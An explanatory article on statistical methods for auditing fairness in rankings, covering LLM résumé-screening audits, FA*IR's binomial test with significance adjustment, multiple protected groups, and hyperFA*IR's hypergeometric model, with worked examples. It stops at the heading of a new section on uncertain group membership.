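Forcing a ranking system to break ties can create an apparent bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) had nine language models compare pairs of résumés. When the models could declare a tie, seven of them did so for at least 94% of pairs. When they had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the candidate who came first in the prompt, and one comparison between ethnic groups produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths guideline's threshold of 0.8. That disparity vanished once the models could declare ties. But allowing ties may not be enough. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that models did not reliably abstain when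 candidates were equally qualified.

Another mistake is to check only one convenient prefix length. The list with B in places 7 to 10, for example, has a perfect skew at k = 10. Other single-cutoff measures have the same weakness. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, inserted demographic details into the résumés of 100 artificial candidates for five jobs. The share of candidates who kept their place on the shortlist stayed within tolerance for all nine kinds of detail, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking gave borderline results. Some of these may be noise, since one came from the neutral version with no demographic detail.

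Finally, the groups may be too broad. In *Intersectional fair ranking via subgroup divergence*, Pastor and Bonchi (2024) ranked law students by admission test score. Women scored 0.5 points below the overall average, but African-American women (4% of the students) scored 7.7 points below it, and white women (35%) scored 0.5 points above it. A ranking could meet a minimum for women by promoting only white women.

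### Searching for under-represented subgroups

Auditors may not know in advance which groups to check. Li, Moskovitch and Jagadish (2023), in *Detection of Groups with Biased Representation in Ranking*, give the example of a model that assigned students' grades when the pandemic stopped exams. Because it relied on each school's past results, it marked down strong students in poor districts. Few auditors would have thought to treat each school as a protected group.

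The method defines groups by one or more attributes, such as "female" or "female with a rural address". For each k, it starts with groups defined by a single attribute, skips those below a minimum size, and flags any with too few members in the top k. If a group has enough members, the search adds another attribute and checks the smaller groups inside it. The top k+1 differs from the top k by one candidate, so faster versions reuse much of the previous search.

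The number of groups to report can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, so no algorithm can always list them in a reasonable time. But in tests on three datasets, the method reported fewer than 100 groups about 98% of the time.

In one of the datasets, Li and colleagues ranked 395 Portuguese students by final mathematics grade. They allowed slack by setting each group's minimum at 80% of its proportional share. The 88 students with rural addresses had a proportional share of 2.2 of the first ten places, so their minimum was 1.8. Only one was in the top ten, so the search flagged the group, along with female students. The minimum is not rounded, so every ranking would fail at k = 1 if both sexes were large enough to check, because only one sex can hold first place. Li and colleagues avoided this by starting at k = 10.

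The search does not examine subgroups of a group it has already flagged. This keeps the report short but can again hide differences within broad groups. If women in the law-school ranking fell below their minimum, the search would report "women" without finding that white women were doing well. An earlier method that reports every sufficiently large subgroup returned 28 groups for the same Portuguese students, while Li and colleagues' proportional bound returned two. A search over many groups will also find some that fall below their minimum by chance, so Pastor and Bonchi test each subgroup's difference for statistical significance.

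### Recent audits of recruitment rankings

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) audited candidate recommendations at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Between April 2023 and July 2025, a matching model recommended 100 CVs for each of 58,765 jobs. They divided women's selection rate by men's, using all the CVs online that month as the pool. This is the skew ratio described above, applied to two groups.

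The ratio was 0.64 for the 100 recommendations and 0.70 for the top K, where K is the number of people recruiters contacted about the job, 23 on average. Women make up about 48% of the people in the database whose gender is known. If the pool had the same mix, women would hold about 37% of the 100 places and 39% of the top K. Under that assumption, a shortlist of 23 would have roughly two fewer women than a proportional one.

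Recruiters could ignore the recommendations and search for themselves. The ratio among the people they contacted was 0.81 when they did this and 0.85 when they looked at the recommendations first. Recruiters decided for each job whether to look, so the gap may reflect differences between the jobs.

These figures combine all the jobs in a month, so they don't show whether a particular list would pass a prefix check. They also compare each month's selections with everyone in the database, qualified or not. If more of the vacancies were in male-dominated occupations, the ratio would fall below one even if every list matched its own qualified candidates. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Kaya and Bogers compared the people recruiters contacted with the CVs in the same job category, women were over-represented in only 13 of 87 categories. But that comparison covers recruiters'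 choices, not the model's rankings.

Audits with artificial CVs can isolate the effect of gender more cleanly. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) changed the gendered wording of CVs and tested models that rank them by the similarity of their text to a job. In English and Dutch, the top ten stayed the same. In French, one model's two top tens shared about three CVs (an overlap of 0.20), and a smaller version of the model had none in common in French or German. These results show that the rankings react to gendered wording, but not that either gender loses places. For example, another model moved French CVs by 162 places with almost no net advantage to men or women.

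In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested language models that rank applicants side by side, re-examining an earlier finding that models penalise some minority applicants. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Their hiring data were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the published one, but their ranking data for lending and medical triage were not. The models also favoured the first applicant in the prompt by as much as any demographic effect. An auditor who does not shuffle the applicants could easily mistake this for bias against whichever group came later.

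## Testing whether a shortfall could be chance

The score order in the running example fails the exact check at six of its ten prefixes, but it is never short by more than one member of B. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that small. If an employer filled every place by lottery and gave B a 40% chance each time, the first three places would all go to A in 22% of lists.

Zehlike and colleagues designed FA*IR to tolerate gaps like this. Under their criterion, ranked group fairness, a ranking fails only if some prefix has so few members of the protected group that chance is an unlikely explanation.

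### The test at one prefix

The test needs a model of how a fair ranking is produced. FA*IR uses the one from *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (2016), by Yang and Stoyanovich, which fills the list from the top and tosses a weighted coin for each place. With probability p, the place goes to the best remaining candidate in the protected group. Otherwise it goes to the best remaining candidate outside the group.

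Yang and Stoyanovich used the procedure to generate artificial rankings with different degrees of unfairness. A probability of 0 puts the whole protected group last, and a probability of 1 puts it first. Zehlike and colleagues treat the output as fair when the probability equals the group's minimum target share.

In this model, scores decide the order within each group, but only the coin decides which group gets the next place. According to the survey by Zehlike and colleagues, the reasoning is that if a morally irrelevant circumstance such as gender affects people's scores, a fair procedure should compare candidates only with others in the same group.

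The number of protected candidates in the top k then follows a binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in k tosses of a coin. If the top k contains x protected candidates, the p-value is the probability that the fair process would put x or fewer there:

F(x; k, p) = sum over i from 0 to x of C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of k. The prefix fails if this probability is at or below the significance level α, which Zehlike and colleagues set to 0.1. Only a shortfall can fail the test. A list with nobody but protected candidates would pass.

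If the target for B is 40%, the chance that a top five has no members of B is 0.6⁵, or 0.078, so a top five without B fails. The chance of at most one member is 0.337, so a top five with one member passes, and the minimum at k = 5 is one. Repeating this for every k gives a table of minimum counts. As with exact bounds, an auditor can check a ranking by counting the members of B in each top k and comparing the counts with the table.

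| Prefix length k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum for B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| FA*IR minimum (p = 0.4, α = 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Members of B in the score order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| p-value | 0.600 | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.475 | 0.337 | 0.233 | 0.420 | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.382 |
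| Members of B in the list with B at the bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| p-value | 0.600 | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.130 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.159 | 0.315 | 0.483 | 0.633 |

The score order passes at every prefix. Its lowest p-value is 0.216, at k = 3, more than twice the threshold. The list with B in places 7 to 10 fails at k = 5 and k = 6, even though it meets the quota of four in the top ten. So the test still detects a group missing from the top of the list, but only after a longer gap than the exact check requires.

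Other tools have adopted the test. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (2018) describes one that summarizes a ranking's properties in the style of a food label. Its fairness panel reports the FA*IR result alongside two other statistical tests, and labels the ranking fair or unfair on each test based on the p-value.

### Three job searches on XING

Zehlike and colleagues illustrate the test with the first ten results of three XING searches. The protected group is the gender that is less common at the top of the list, which is women for economists and copywriters and men for market research analysts.

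| Search | Protected group | Protected candidates in the top 10 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | Women | 1, in first place | fails | fails |
| Market research analyst | Men | 2 | passes | fails |
| Copywriter | Women | 1, in seventh place | fails | fails |

At p = 0.4, the top five must include at least one protected candidate and the top nine at least two. The copywriter list fails the first requirement because its only woman is seventh. The economist list fails the second because it has a woman in first place but no other woman in the top nine. Only the analyst list passes. At p = 0.5, the top ten must include at least three protected candidates, and none of the lists has that many.

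The result therefore depends heavily on p. *FAIRSEARCH* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2020), which describes a plug-in that adds the method to a search engine, reuses the economist list and shows that it passes at p = 0.3. At that share a list needs only one protected candidate in the first seven places, so the other two lists would pass as well.

Failing the test at a given p doesn't show that the site discriminated. Women's share of the first forty economists was 0.27. If each place went to a woman at random with that probability, about a third of the resulting lists would fail at p = 0.4. Zehlike and colleagues did not know how XING ranked people, and they assumed gender had at least partly influenced the results. They expect users of the method to have established separately that the disadvantage is unjustified, and to take p from a law or a voluntary commitment.

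### Why testing every prefix rejects too many fair rankings

At a significance level of 0.1, a test at a single prefix fails roughly 10% of fair rankings. But a ranking of ten places has ten prefixes and must pass the test at every one, so the overall share of fair rankings that fail can exceed the intended 10%.

In the running example, the minimum for B rises to one at k = 5 and to two at k = 9. A fair process leaves B out of the top five 7.8% of the time. In another 3.4% of rankings, B has exactly one member in the top five and none in the next four places, so the ranking passes at k = 5 but fails at k = 9. In total, a fair process fails 11.1% of the time, or 12.9% with p = 0.5. The excess over the significance level grows as the list gets longer.

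The usual remedy is to use a stricter significance level for each test. If the k tests were independent, Šidák's correction would give the right level for each, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k). For ten tests at an overall α of 0.1, this is 0.0105.

But the tests on a ranking are far from independent, because each prefix contains all the shorter ones. A list with no members of B in the top six also has none in the top five, so the two tests mostly fail together. Ten independent tests at 0.1 would reject 65% of fair rankings, while these reject 11%. Šidák's correction assumes independence, so it corrects far more than necessary. In the running example, it would remove every requirement before k = 9, where B would need only one member. Only 1% of fair rankings would then fail, and even the list with B in places 7 to 10 would pass.

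### Computing the adjusted level block by block

Finding a suitable significance level requires knowing how many fair rankings a given table rejects. A list of 100 places has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of groups, far too many to add up individually. Zehlike and colleagues avoid this with a procedure called AdjustSignificance, which divides the ranking into blocks that each end where the minimum count goes up.

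It is enough to check a ranking at the end of each block. Between those positions the minimum stays the same, and the number of protected candidates can't fall as the prefix gets longer, so a ranking that passes at the end of one block also passes at every position before the end of the next.

In the running example, the first block is places 1 to 5 and the second is places 6 to 9.

1. Find the probability of each possible number of members of B in the first block. These are 0.078 for none, 0.259 for one, 0.346 for two, and so on.
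2. Set the probability for none to zero, because those rankings have failed.
3. Combine the remaining probabilities with those for the second block. For example, the probability of still having one member after nine places is 0.259 × 0.6⁴, or 0.034.
4. Set that to zero too, because the minimum is now two.
5. Add up what remains. The sum is 0.889, the probability that a fair ranking passes, so the probability of rejection is 0.111.

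In general, let S(j, i) be the probability that a fair ranking has passed the first j blocks and contains i protected candidates so far. If block j has b(j) places, then

S(j, i) = sum over r of S(j−1, i−r) × f(r; b(j), p) if i ≥ j, and 0 if i < j,

where f(r; b, p) is the binomial probability of exactly r protected candidates in b places. The calculation starts with S(0, 0) = 1. The rejection probability is one minus the sum of S(j, i) over all i after the last block. The time this takes grows with the square of the list's length.

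A binary search then finds the adjusted significance level. It tries a level, computes the rejection probability, and moves the level down if the probability is above α or up if it is below. The result depends only on p, α and the length of the list, so an auditor can compute the table without any candidate data and reuse it. Zehlike and colleagues also checked the calculation by generating 10,000 fair rankings at a time, and the share that failed closely matched the computed probability.

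The table below gives their adjusted levels for p = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The last row comes from applying each level to the top ten.

| Places in the list | 40 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted significance | 0.0313 | 0.0207 | 0.0096 | 0.0084 |
| Šidák's correction | 0.0026 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| Protected candidates required in the top 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At 40 places the adjusted level is about 12 times Šidák's, and at 1,000 places it is about 90 times as high.

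As the last row shows, the top ten must include three protected candidates when the list has only ten places, but only one when the same ten people head a list of 1,000. Each test further down the list uses up some of the permitted 10% of false rejections, which leaves less for the top, where readers look most. An auditor should therefore decide before the test how far down readers are likely to look, and test only that far.

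### Why short lists had no solution

The original procedure could not find an adjusted level for some lists. With 40 places, it found none for any p from 0.1 to 0.4, and with 100 places, it found none for p = 0.1 or 0.2.

The rejection probability changes in jumps because the minimum counts are whole numbers. Lowering the significance level slightly usually changes nothing, but when one of the minimums drops by one, the rejection probability falls abruptly. In the running example, any level from 0.078 to 0.1 gives the same table of minimums and rejects 11.1% of fair rankings. Just below 0.078, the minimum at k = 5 falls from one to zero and the rejection probability drops to 8.7%, so no level gives exactly 10%. Long lists have many more possible tables, and the jumps between them are smaller.

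Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo (2020), in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups*, solved this by searching over tables instead of levels. They call the sum of a table's entries its mass. The table for the running example has a mass of 8, and the next one down has a mass of 7. Lowering the level never raises any entry, so for a given p and list length, different tables always have different masses. The search can therefore order the tables by mass and stop when no other table lies between the two it is comparing. It then returns whichever of the two has the rejection probability closest to α.

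The total false rejection rate closest to α may be slightly above it. Here it is 11.1%, from the unadjusted table. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025), a version of the test for small pools, instead uses the largest level that keeps the total at or below α. Applied to the binomial test, this rule selects the table with 8.7%, which is safer for an auditor who has promised a false rejection rate of no more than 10%.

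The two tables differ only at k = 5, and the score order passes both. The choice of adjustment also doesn't affect the XING results at p = 0.4, and at p = 0.5 all three lists still fail with either one.

Zehlike and colleagues also use the adjusted test to score rankings. A ranking's score is the largest α at which it still passes, so a higher score means better representation of the protected group. For the score order, this value is about 0.31, because 31% of fair rankings have at least one prefix with a p-value of 0.216 or less.

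### Several protected groups

Running the binomial test separately for each group can cause problems when a ranking is repaired, because moving one protected group up can push another down. *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten credit applicants. Ranked by score, eight older white applicants come first, followed by an older black applicant in ninth place and a young white applicant in tenth. The last two belong to different protected groups, each with a minimum share of 0.3, so each group should have a member in the top seven. Repairing the ranking only for young white applicants moves the young white applicant up to seventh and pushes the older black applicant down to tenth.

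Merging the two groups into one with a share of 0.6 does not solve the problem. If the scores are more biased against young applicants than against older black applicants, the merged group can meet its minimum mostly with older black applicants. In the example, they take places 3, 5 and 7, and the first young applicant comes ninth. In a real German credit dataset with five protected groups, the merged test accepted the score order, but a test that kept the groups apart rejected it.

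That test replaces the coin with a die that has one side for each group, weighted by the target shares. The counts then follow a multinomial distribution. The p-value for a prefix is the probability that every protected group has at most its observed number of members at the same time:

F(x₁, x₂, …) = probability that X₁ ≤ x₁ and X₂ ≤ x₂ and so on,

where X₁, X₂ and so on are the numbers of members that the die would give each protected group.

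Suppose there are two protected groups, each with a share of one third, and α is 0.1 without adjustment. A top two with no protected candidates has a p-value of 1/9, or 0.11, and passes, but a top three with none has a p-value of 1/27, or 0.04, and fails. So the top three must include at least one protected candidate, from either group.

At k = 4, one protected candidate is no longer enough, since the p-value is 5/81, or 0.06. One member of each group passes with a p-value of 0.26, and two members of one group with none of the other pass with 0.14. Because more than one combination passes, a single table of minimums no longer works. Zehlike and colleagues instead use a tree in which each level is a place in the ranking and each branch is a different combination of minimums. A list with two members of the first group and none of the second at k = 4 must have either a third member of the first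 group or one member of the second by k = 5.

Extra members of one group can therefore make up for a shortfall in another, but only to a limited extent. The chance that a group with a share of one third has nobody in the top six is (2/3)⁶, or 0.09. That is below 0.1, so neither group can be missing from the top six, however many members the other has there.

The tree takes a lot of computation. At each place, a branch can split into as many new branches as there are protected groups, so the tree can grow exponentially with the length of the list. The block calculation cannot be used here, so the software estimates the rejection probability by generating 10,000 fair rankings with the die and testing them all against the tree. If too many or too few fail, it builds a new tree. Zehlike and colleagues save time by merging duplicate branches and by storing only half of the tree when the groups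 have equal shares. Even so, a tree for 100 places and six protected groups takes several weeks to compute. It can be reused for other candidates, but changing any target share requires a new one.

Simulation also makes the adjusted level less precise. In one experiment with 1,500 places and a single protected group, the score order passed the binomial test but failed the multinomial one, although in theory the two should agree. Zehlike and colleagues recommend the binomial test whenever there is only one protected group.

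### How large a shortfall the test allows

A group can pass the test with far less than its share of a short list. In the running example, B would pass with only places 5 and 9, half of the four places it is due. Under the logarithmic weights used earlier, those two places give B 15% of the attention, while every list that satisfies the exact minimums gives it at least 33%.

Small groups get less protection from the test than large ones. If a group's target share is 10%, a ranking can leave it out of the first 21 places and still pass the unadjusted test, while the exact minimum guarantees the group a place in the top ten.

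Defenders of the test reply that a short list can't provide stronger evidence. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues point out that the top three may well all come from one group even when two groups are the same size. If a fair coin flip decides which group fills each place, this happens a quarter of the time. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly criticizes audits that compare a single estimate with a fixed threshold, because they ignore sampling error, which is largest for small groups.

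The next table uses the binomial model to show the trade-off between the checks. It gives the share of ten-place rankings that would fail each check if each place had the probability in the first column of going to B. The target share is 40% in every row, and the FA*IR column uses the unadjusted table.

| Actual chance that a place goes to B | Fail the exact minimums | Fail the FA*IR test |
|---|---|---|
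| 40% (fair) | 50% | 11% |
| 30% | 74% | 25% |
| 20% | 91% | 50% |

The exact check is a poor test of whether the process was fair, because half of the rankings from a fair process fail it. But the FA*IR test passes half of the rankings from a process that gives B only half its proportional share, so passing it on a list of ten is weak evidence that the process is fair.

More lists would make it easier to tell a persistent shortfall from chance. If an employer produced five lists like the score order, for different jobs with the same 40% target, B would hold 15 of the 50 places. The p-value for that total is 0.096, so the combined lists would just fail at the 0.1 level. With ten such lists, the p-value would be about 0.025. FA*IR would pass all ten because it tests each list separately. An auditor who suspects a persistent shortfall should also test the total count across lists.

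The reply about small samples works only if the question is whether the process was biased. If a law or policy entitles B to four of the ten places, a list with two breaks the rule, however likely that was to happen by chance. The same problem arises when software uses the table to build rankings, as FA*IR's re-ranking step does. A fair process would produce very low counts only occasionally, and higher counts in other lists would offset them. But software that adds protected candidates only when the table requires them can leave the group at the minimum every time.

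## Testing when the pool of candidates is small

The binomial test assumes that every place has the same chance of going to a member of the protected group, however many places the group already holds. That works well when an employer picks ten people from thousands. But when a list takes up much of the pool, each choice noticeably changes the makeup of the remaining candidates.

*New Approach Fixes Flaw in Fairness Algorithms*, from the Complexity Science Hub, where hyperFA\*IR originated, gives the example of a conference with 20 places and 50 applicants, 15 of whom (30%) are women. If the first five places go to men, 15 of the remaining 45 applicants are women, so a random choice for the sixth place has a 33% chance of selecting a woman. FA\*IR still uses 30%, because it treats every place as a toss of the same weighted coin. HyperFA\*IR replaces the coin toss with a random draw from the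 remaining applicants.

### Two models of a fair draw

Coin flips with a fixed probability cannot fill a long list from a small pool, because one group eventually runs out. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues define a finite binomial model to allow for this. A coin flip fills each place while both groups have candidates left, and then the remaining group takes the rest. The ordinary binomial formula in FA\*IR matches this model only for prefixes no longer than the smaller group, which has eight members in the running example.

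In the hypergeometric model, every remaining candidate is equally likely to take the next place. Suppose the pool has m candidates, s of them protected, and the first j places hold y protected candidates. The next place then goes to a protected candidate with probability (s − y)/(m − j). Filling the whole list this way is the same as shuffling the pool.

The number of protected candidates in the top k then follows the hypergeometric distribution. For a top k that contains x of them, the p-value becomes

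F(x; k) = sum over i from 0 to x of C(s, i) × C(m − s, k − i) ÷ C(m, k).

C(m, k) counts every possible top k, and the product above it counts those that include exactly i protected people.

In the paper's example, conference organisers rank ten applicants, three of whom are protected. Under both the coin model and the hypergeometric model, the first place has a 30% chance of going to a protected applicant. If the first two places go to one applicant from each group, two of the remaining eight are protected, and the hypergeometric probability falls to 25%. If one applicant from each group remains when the ninth place is filled, it is 50%. Under the coin model, the probability stays at 30% in both cases.

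The choice between a binomial and a hypergeometric model can change the result. Suppose three of ten applicants are protected and none of them is in the top five. The binomial p-value is 0.7⁵, or 0.168, so the list passes at α = 0.1. But only 21 of the 252 possible top fives leave out all three protected applicants, so the hypergeometric p-value is 0.083 and the list fails.

The binomial formula is inaccurate when there are nine places for ten applicants, three of whom are protected. Only one applicant misses out, so the top nine must include two or three protected applicants, but the formula assigns a 47% probability to other, impossible numbers.

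### The running example

The next table shows the results of both tests on the score order, with 8 members of B in a pool of 20. The minimums are for α = 0.1 and are not adjusted for testing several prefixes.

| Prefix length k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of B in the score order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Binomial p-value | 0.600 | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.475 | 0.337 | 0.233 | 0.420 | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.382 |
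| Hypergeometric p-value | 0.600 | 0.347 | 0.193 | 0.465 | 0.307 | 0.187 | 0.392 | 0.260 | 0.157 | 0.325 |
| Binomial minimum for B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hypergeometric minimum for B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Under the hypergeometric test, the lowest p-value falls from 0.216 (at k = 3) to 0.157 (at k = 9), so the score order still passes, but by a smaller margin. The two models differ most towards the end of the list, where the hypergeometric test requires one more member of B at k = 8 and at k = 10.

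The size of the pool causes the difference. If the pool had 200 candidates, 80 of them from B, the hypergeometric p-value at k = 9 would be 0.226, close to the binomial value of 0.232. A common rule of thumb is that the two distributions start to diverge once the list takes more than 10% of the pool, and here the ten places take half of it.

### Why the test is stricter

When candidates are drawn without replacement, each member of A who takes a place raises B's chance of getting the next one, so a long run of members of A is rarer than it would be with coin tosses. The number of members of B in the top k therefore varies less, and its variance is the binomial variance multiplied by (m − k)/(m − 1). For the top ten in the running example, the standard deviation is 1.1 members of B instead of 1.5.

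A shortfall of a given size is therefore stronger evidence against a fair process. As Cartier van Dissel and colleagues explain, Uhlmann compared the two distributions in 1966. If x is at least one below the expected number, pk, the probability of x or fewer is no higher under the hypergeometric model than under the binomial. (The paper prints this inequality for the probability of exactly x, where it can fail. The chance of exactly three members of B in the top ten is 0.240 under the hypergeometric model and 0.215 under the binomial.)

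### Why checking the top also covers the bottom

The top nine of the score order include two of the eight members of B, so the other 11 candidates include six. "Two or fewer in the top nine" and "six or more in the bottom 11" describe the same shuffles, so both have a probability of 0.157. A two-sided test, which checks for both a surplus and a shortage, therefore always gives the same result for the top k as for everyone below them. A one-sided test for a shortage at the top also detects a surplus at the bottom, but not a shortage there.

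The finite binomial model has no such symmetry. In the example with ten applicants, the last place goes to a protected applicant whenever the seven others run out first. With a 30% coin this happens 46% of the time, though only 30% of the applicants are protected. A process that counts as fair under this model therefore puts protected applicants last too often. This matters when positions low on the list still affect people's chances, as on a waiting list for university places or housing.

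### Adjusting for many prefixes by simulation

Like the binomial test, the hypergeometric test needs a stricter significance level when it covers every prefix. In the running example, the unadjusted hypergeometric minimums reject 12.4% of random orders. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues find the adjusted significance by Monte Carlo simulation, generating many random rankings and measuring how often each result occurs.

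1. Shuffle the pool, keeping the number of protected candidates fixed.
2. Count the protected candidates in each prefix that the audit covers, and compute the p-value for each count.
3. Record the smallest of these p-values.
4. Repeat this many times and sort the recorded values from lowest to highest.
5. Take the value 10% of the way up the sorted list (for α = 0.1) as the adjusted significance.

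About 10% of fair rankings have a smallest p-value at or below that level. Because counts are whole numbers, the rate again cannot be exactly 10% on a short list. In the running example, the adjustment lowers the minimum at k = 10 from three to two and leaves the other minimums unchanged, which reduces the rejection rate to 8.3%.

An auditor can reuse the same shuffles for a shorter list by taking the minimum over fewer prefixes. The method also works for the finite binomial model if the model's coin flips generate the rankings. Its main drawback is that it takes about 1.5 million shuffles to keep the estimated probabilities within 0.1 percentage points of the true ones with 90% confidence. With 10,000 shuffles, the margin is 1.2 percentage points.

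### The fairness score

The simulation also gives a ranking a fairness score, as FA\*IR's adjusted test does. In the simulation, the score is the share of random rankings whose smallest p-value is no higher than the observed ranking's. A ranking fails if its score is below α.

Under the hypergeometric model, the score order has a score of 22%, compared with 31% under the binomial model. The list with B in places 7 to 10 has a score of 3.0%, compared with 7.1%. Both tests reject that list at α = 0.1, but only the hypergeometric test rejects it at α = 0.05.

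The score measures how surprising a ranking is, not how far it departs from proportion. A small shortfall on a long list can get a very low score, while a large shortfall on a short list can get a high one.

### An exact count instead of a simulation

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues chose simulation because they considered FA\*IR's exact calculation infeasible when the draws depend on each other, but computational biologists had already solved the same problem. *Discovering Motifs in Ranked Lists of DNA Sequences* (2007) ranks stretches of DNA by how strongly a protein binds to them and tests whether a short pattern is concentrated near the top. Its statistic is also the smallest hypergeometric p-value over all prefixes. The method tests for a surplus at the top, but the same calculation applies to a shortage because, with two groups, a surplus of one is a shortage of the other.

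It represents each ranking as a path on a grid, with the number of members of A so far on one axis and the number of members of B so far on the other. Each place in the ranking is one step along the path. In the running example, all 125,970 paths run from (0, 0) to (12, 8). Each point on the grid has a single p-value, because the point fixes both the prefix length and the number of members of B.

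The score order's fairness score is the share of paths that hit a marked point, meaning one with a p-value of 0.157 or less. A path hits a marked point if B has nobody in the top four, fewer than two members in the top seven or fewer than three in the top nine. The number of routes to a point that avoid all marked points is zero if the point is marked, and otherwise the sum of the counts for the one or two points just before it. Applying this rule across the grid gives 97,920 paths that avoid every marked point. The other 28,050 are 22.3% of the total, which is the exact score.

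*The XL-mHG Test For Enrichment* (Wagner, 2015) describes an implementation that takes milliseconds for lists with thousands of entries. The implementation also lets the user test only the first L places, as an auditor would for a shortlist. An exact count has no sampling error, so two auditors with the same data get the same score.

### Three cohorts of students

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues applied both models to three cohorts at an elite university that had recently admitted more low-income students through a government scholarship programme. They ranked each cohort by grade point average and tested every prefix of the full ranking at α = 10%. The data are records of students rather than applicants, although the researchers call this an admission study.

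| Cohort | Protected group | Pattern in the ranking | Hypergeometric score | Finite binomial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Students of low socioeconomic status | Under-represented except at the very top | 4.11%, fails | Fails, with a higher score |
| Second | Students of low socioeconomic status | Close to proportional | Above 70%, passes | Above 70%, passes |
| Third | Women | Over-represented except at the very top | 1.68%, fails | Passes |

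The first cohort had 56 students, 58% of whom had low socioeconomic status. With 56 prefixes to test, the adjusted significance was 1.88%. The paper first describes the under-representation, then tests only in that direction. If the data determined the direction, the false rejection rate could be up to twice the intended 10%. Doubling the score to allow for this gives 8.2%, which is still below 10%, so the ranking still fails.

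In the third cohort, roughly the bottom 30% of the ranking were all men. This is not unusual under the finite binomial model, in which one group is expected to run out before the end, but a random shuffle rarely produces such a long run of men.

That result shows an association between gender and grades in one cohort, but not whether the association is unfair. The paper assumes that group membership should have no influence on position, and acknowledges that this doesn't suit every ranking, giving the example of a ranking by height, where a difference between men and women would be justified. Someone who thinks the women simply earned better grades can accept the 1.68% and still disagree that the ranking is unfair.

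### Weighted draws for affirmative action

A random shuffle gives every candidate the same chance, so the hypergeometric model can only test for proportionality to the pool. If an organisation wants to give a group more than its share of the pool, it needs a different model of a fair process. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues propose a draw in which each protected candidate is ω times as likely to be picked as each unprotected candidate. The number of protected candidates in the top k then follows Wallenius' noncentral hypergeometric distribution, and the simulation works as before, with weighted draws instead of shuffles.

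They set ω so that the first place goes to the protected group with the target probability ρ:

ω = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 − p)/p,

where p is the group's share of the pool. If ρ equals p, ω is 1 and the draw is an ordinary shuffle. To give B an even chance of first place in the running example, ω must be 1.5.

The protected group's chance of being picked equals the target only on the first draw. As protected candidates leave the pool, their chance of the next place tends to fall, and the group's share of the list moves towards its share of the pool. In the paper's example, 30 of 100 candidates are protected and the target is 50%, so ω is 2.33. On average, the protected group gets about 49% of the first ten places, 46% of the first 30 and 40% of the first 60. A fair coin toss for each place would use up the protected candidates after about 60 places and leave only the other group for the last 40.

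The Complexity Science Hub presents weighting as a flexible alternative to strict quotas, such as a rule that 40% of those selected must be women. In its example of 20 conference places, that quota would guarantee eight women. A weighted draw with the same target would select about 7.5 on average, and any single draw could select fewer. Weighting therefore cannot replace a legally required quota. It also does not fully answer the objection that quotas are reverse discrimination, since it still favours candidates because of their group.

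Weights can also measure how much a ranking favours or disadvantages a group. The estimate is the ω that makes the observed order most likely. For the score order this is about 0.49, as if each member of B had half the chance of each member of A. But ten places provide very little information, so the approximate 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 1.9, and includes 1, the value for equal treatment.

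### Choosing between the models

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues recommend the hypergeometric model when the list includes a large share of the pool, when the protected group is small, or when the bottom of the ranking matters. They recommend the binomial model when the pool is very large or its size is unknown, as with the first ten results of a web search.

One example of a large selection is a company that shortlists 30 of 50 applicants. The binomial model would overstate the standard deviation by more than 50%, so the hypergeometric model is clearly better in this case.

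The case for the hypergeometric test is weaker in their example of a small group, where 15 of 100 scholarship applicants are successful and five of the 100 are protected. The chance that all five miss out is 0.44 under the hypergeometric model and 0.46 under the binomial, so the choice of model hardly matters. It matters more further down the list. At α = 0.1, a ranking fails the unadjusted hypergeometric test if the group is missing from the first 37 places, and fails the unadjusted binomial test if it is missing from the first 45. The share of the pool that the list takes is therefore a better guide to whether the choice matters than the size of the group alone.

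Both versions of hyperFA\*IR handle only two groups, although the Complexity Science Hub reports that work on handling more is under way. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues provide a free Python package for the test, and the Complexity Science Hub's *Ranks of Disparity* website lets people upload a ranking and test it without writing code. To test a shortlist against its pool, an auditor also needs to know how many candidates from each group were not shortlisted.

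## Checking when group membership is uncertain

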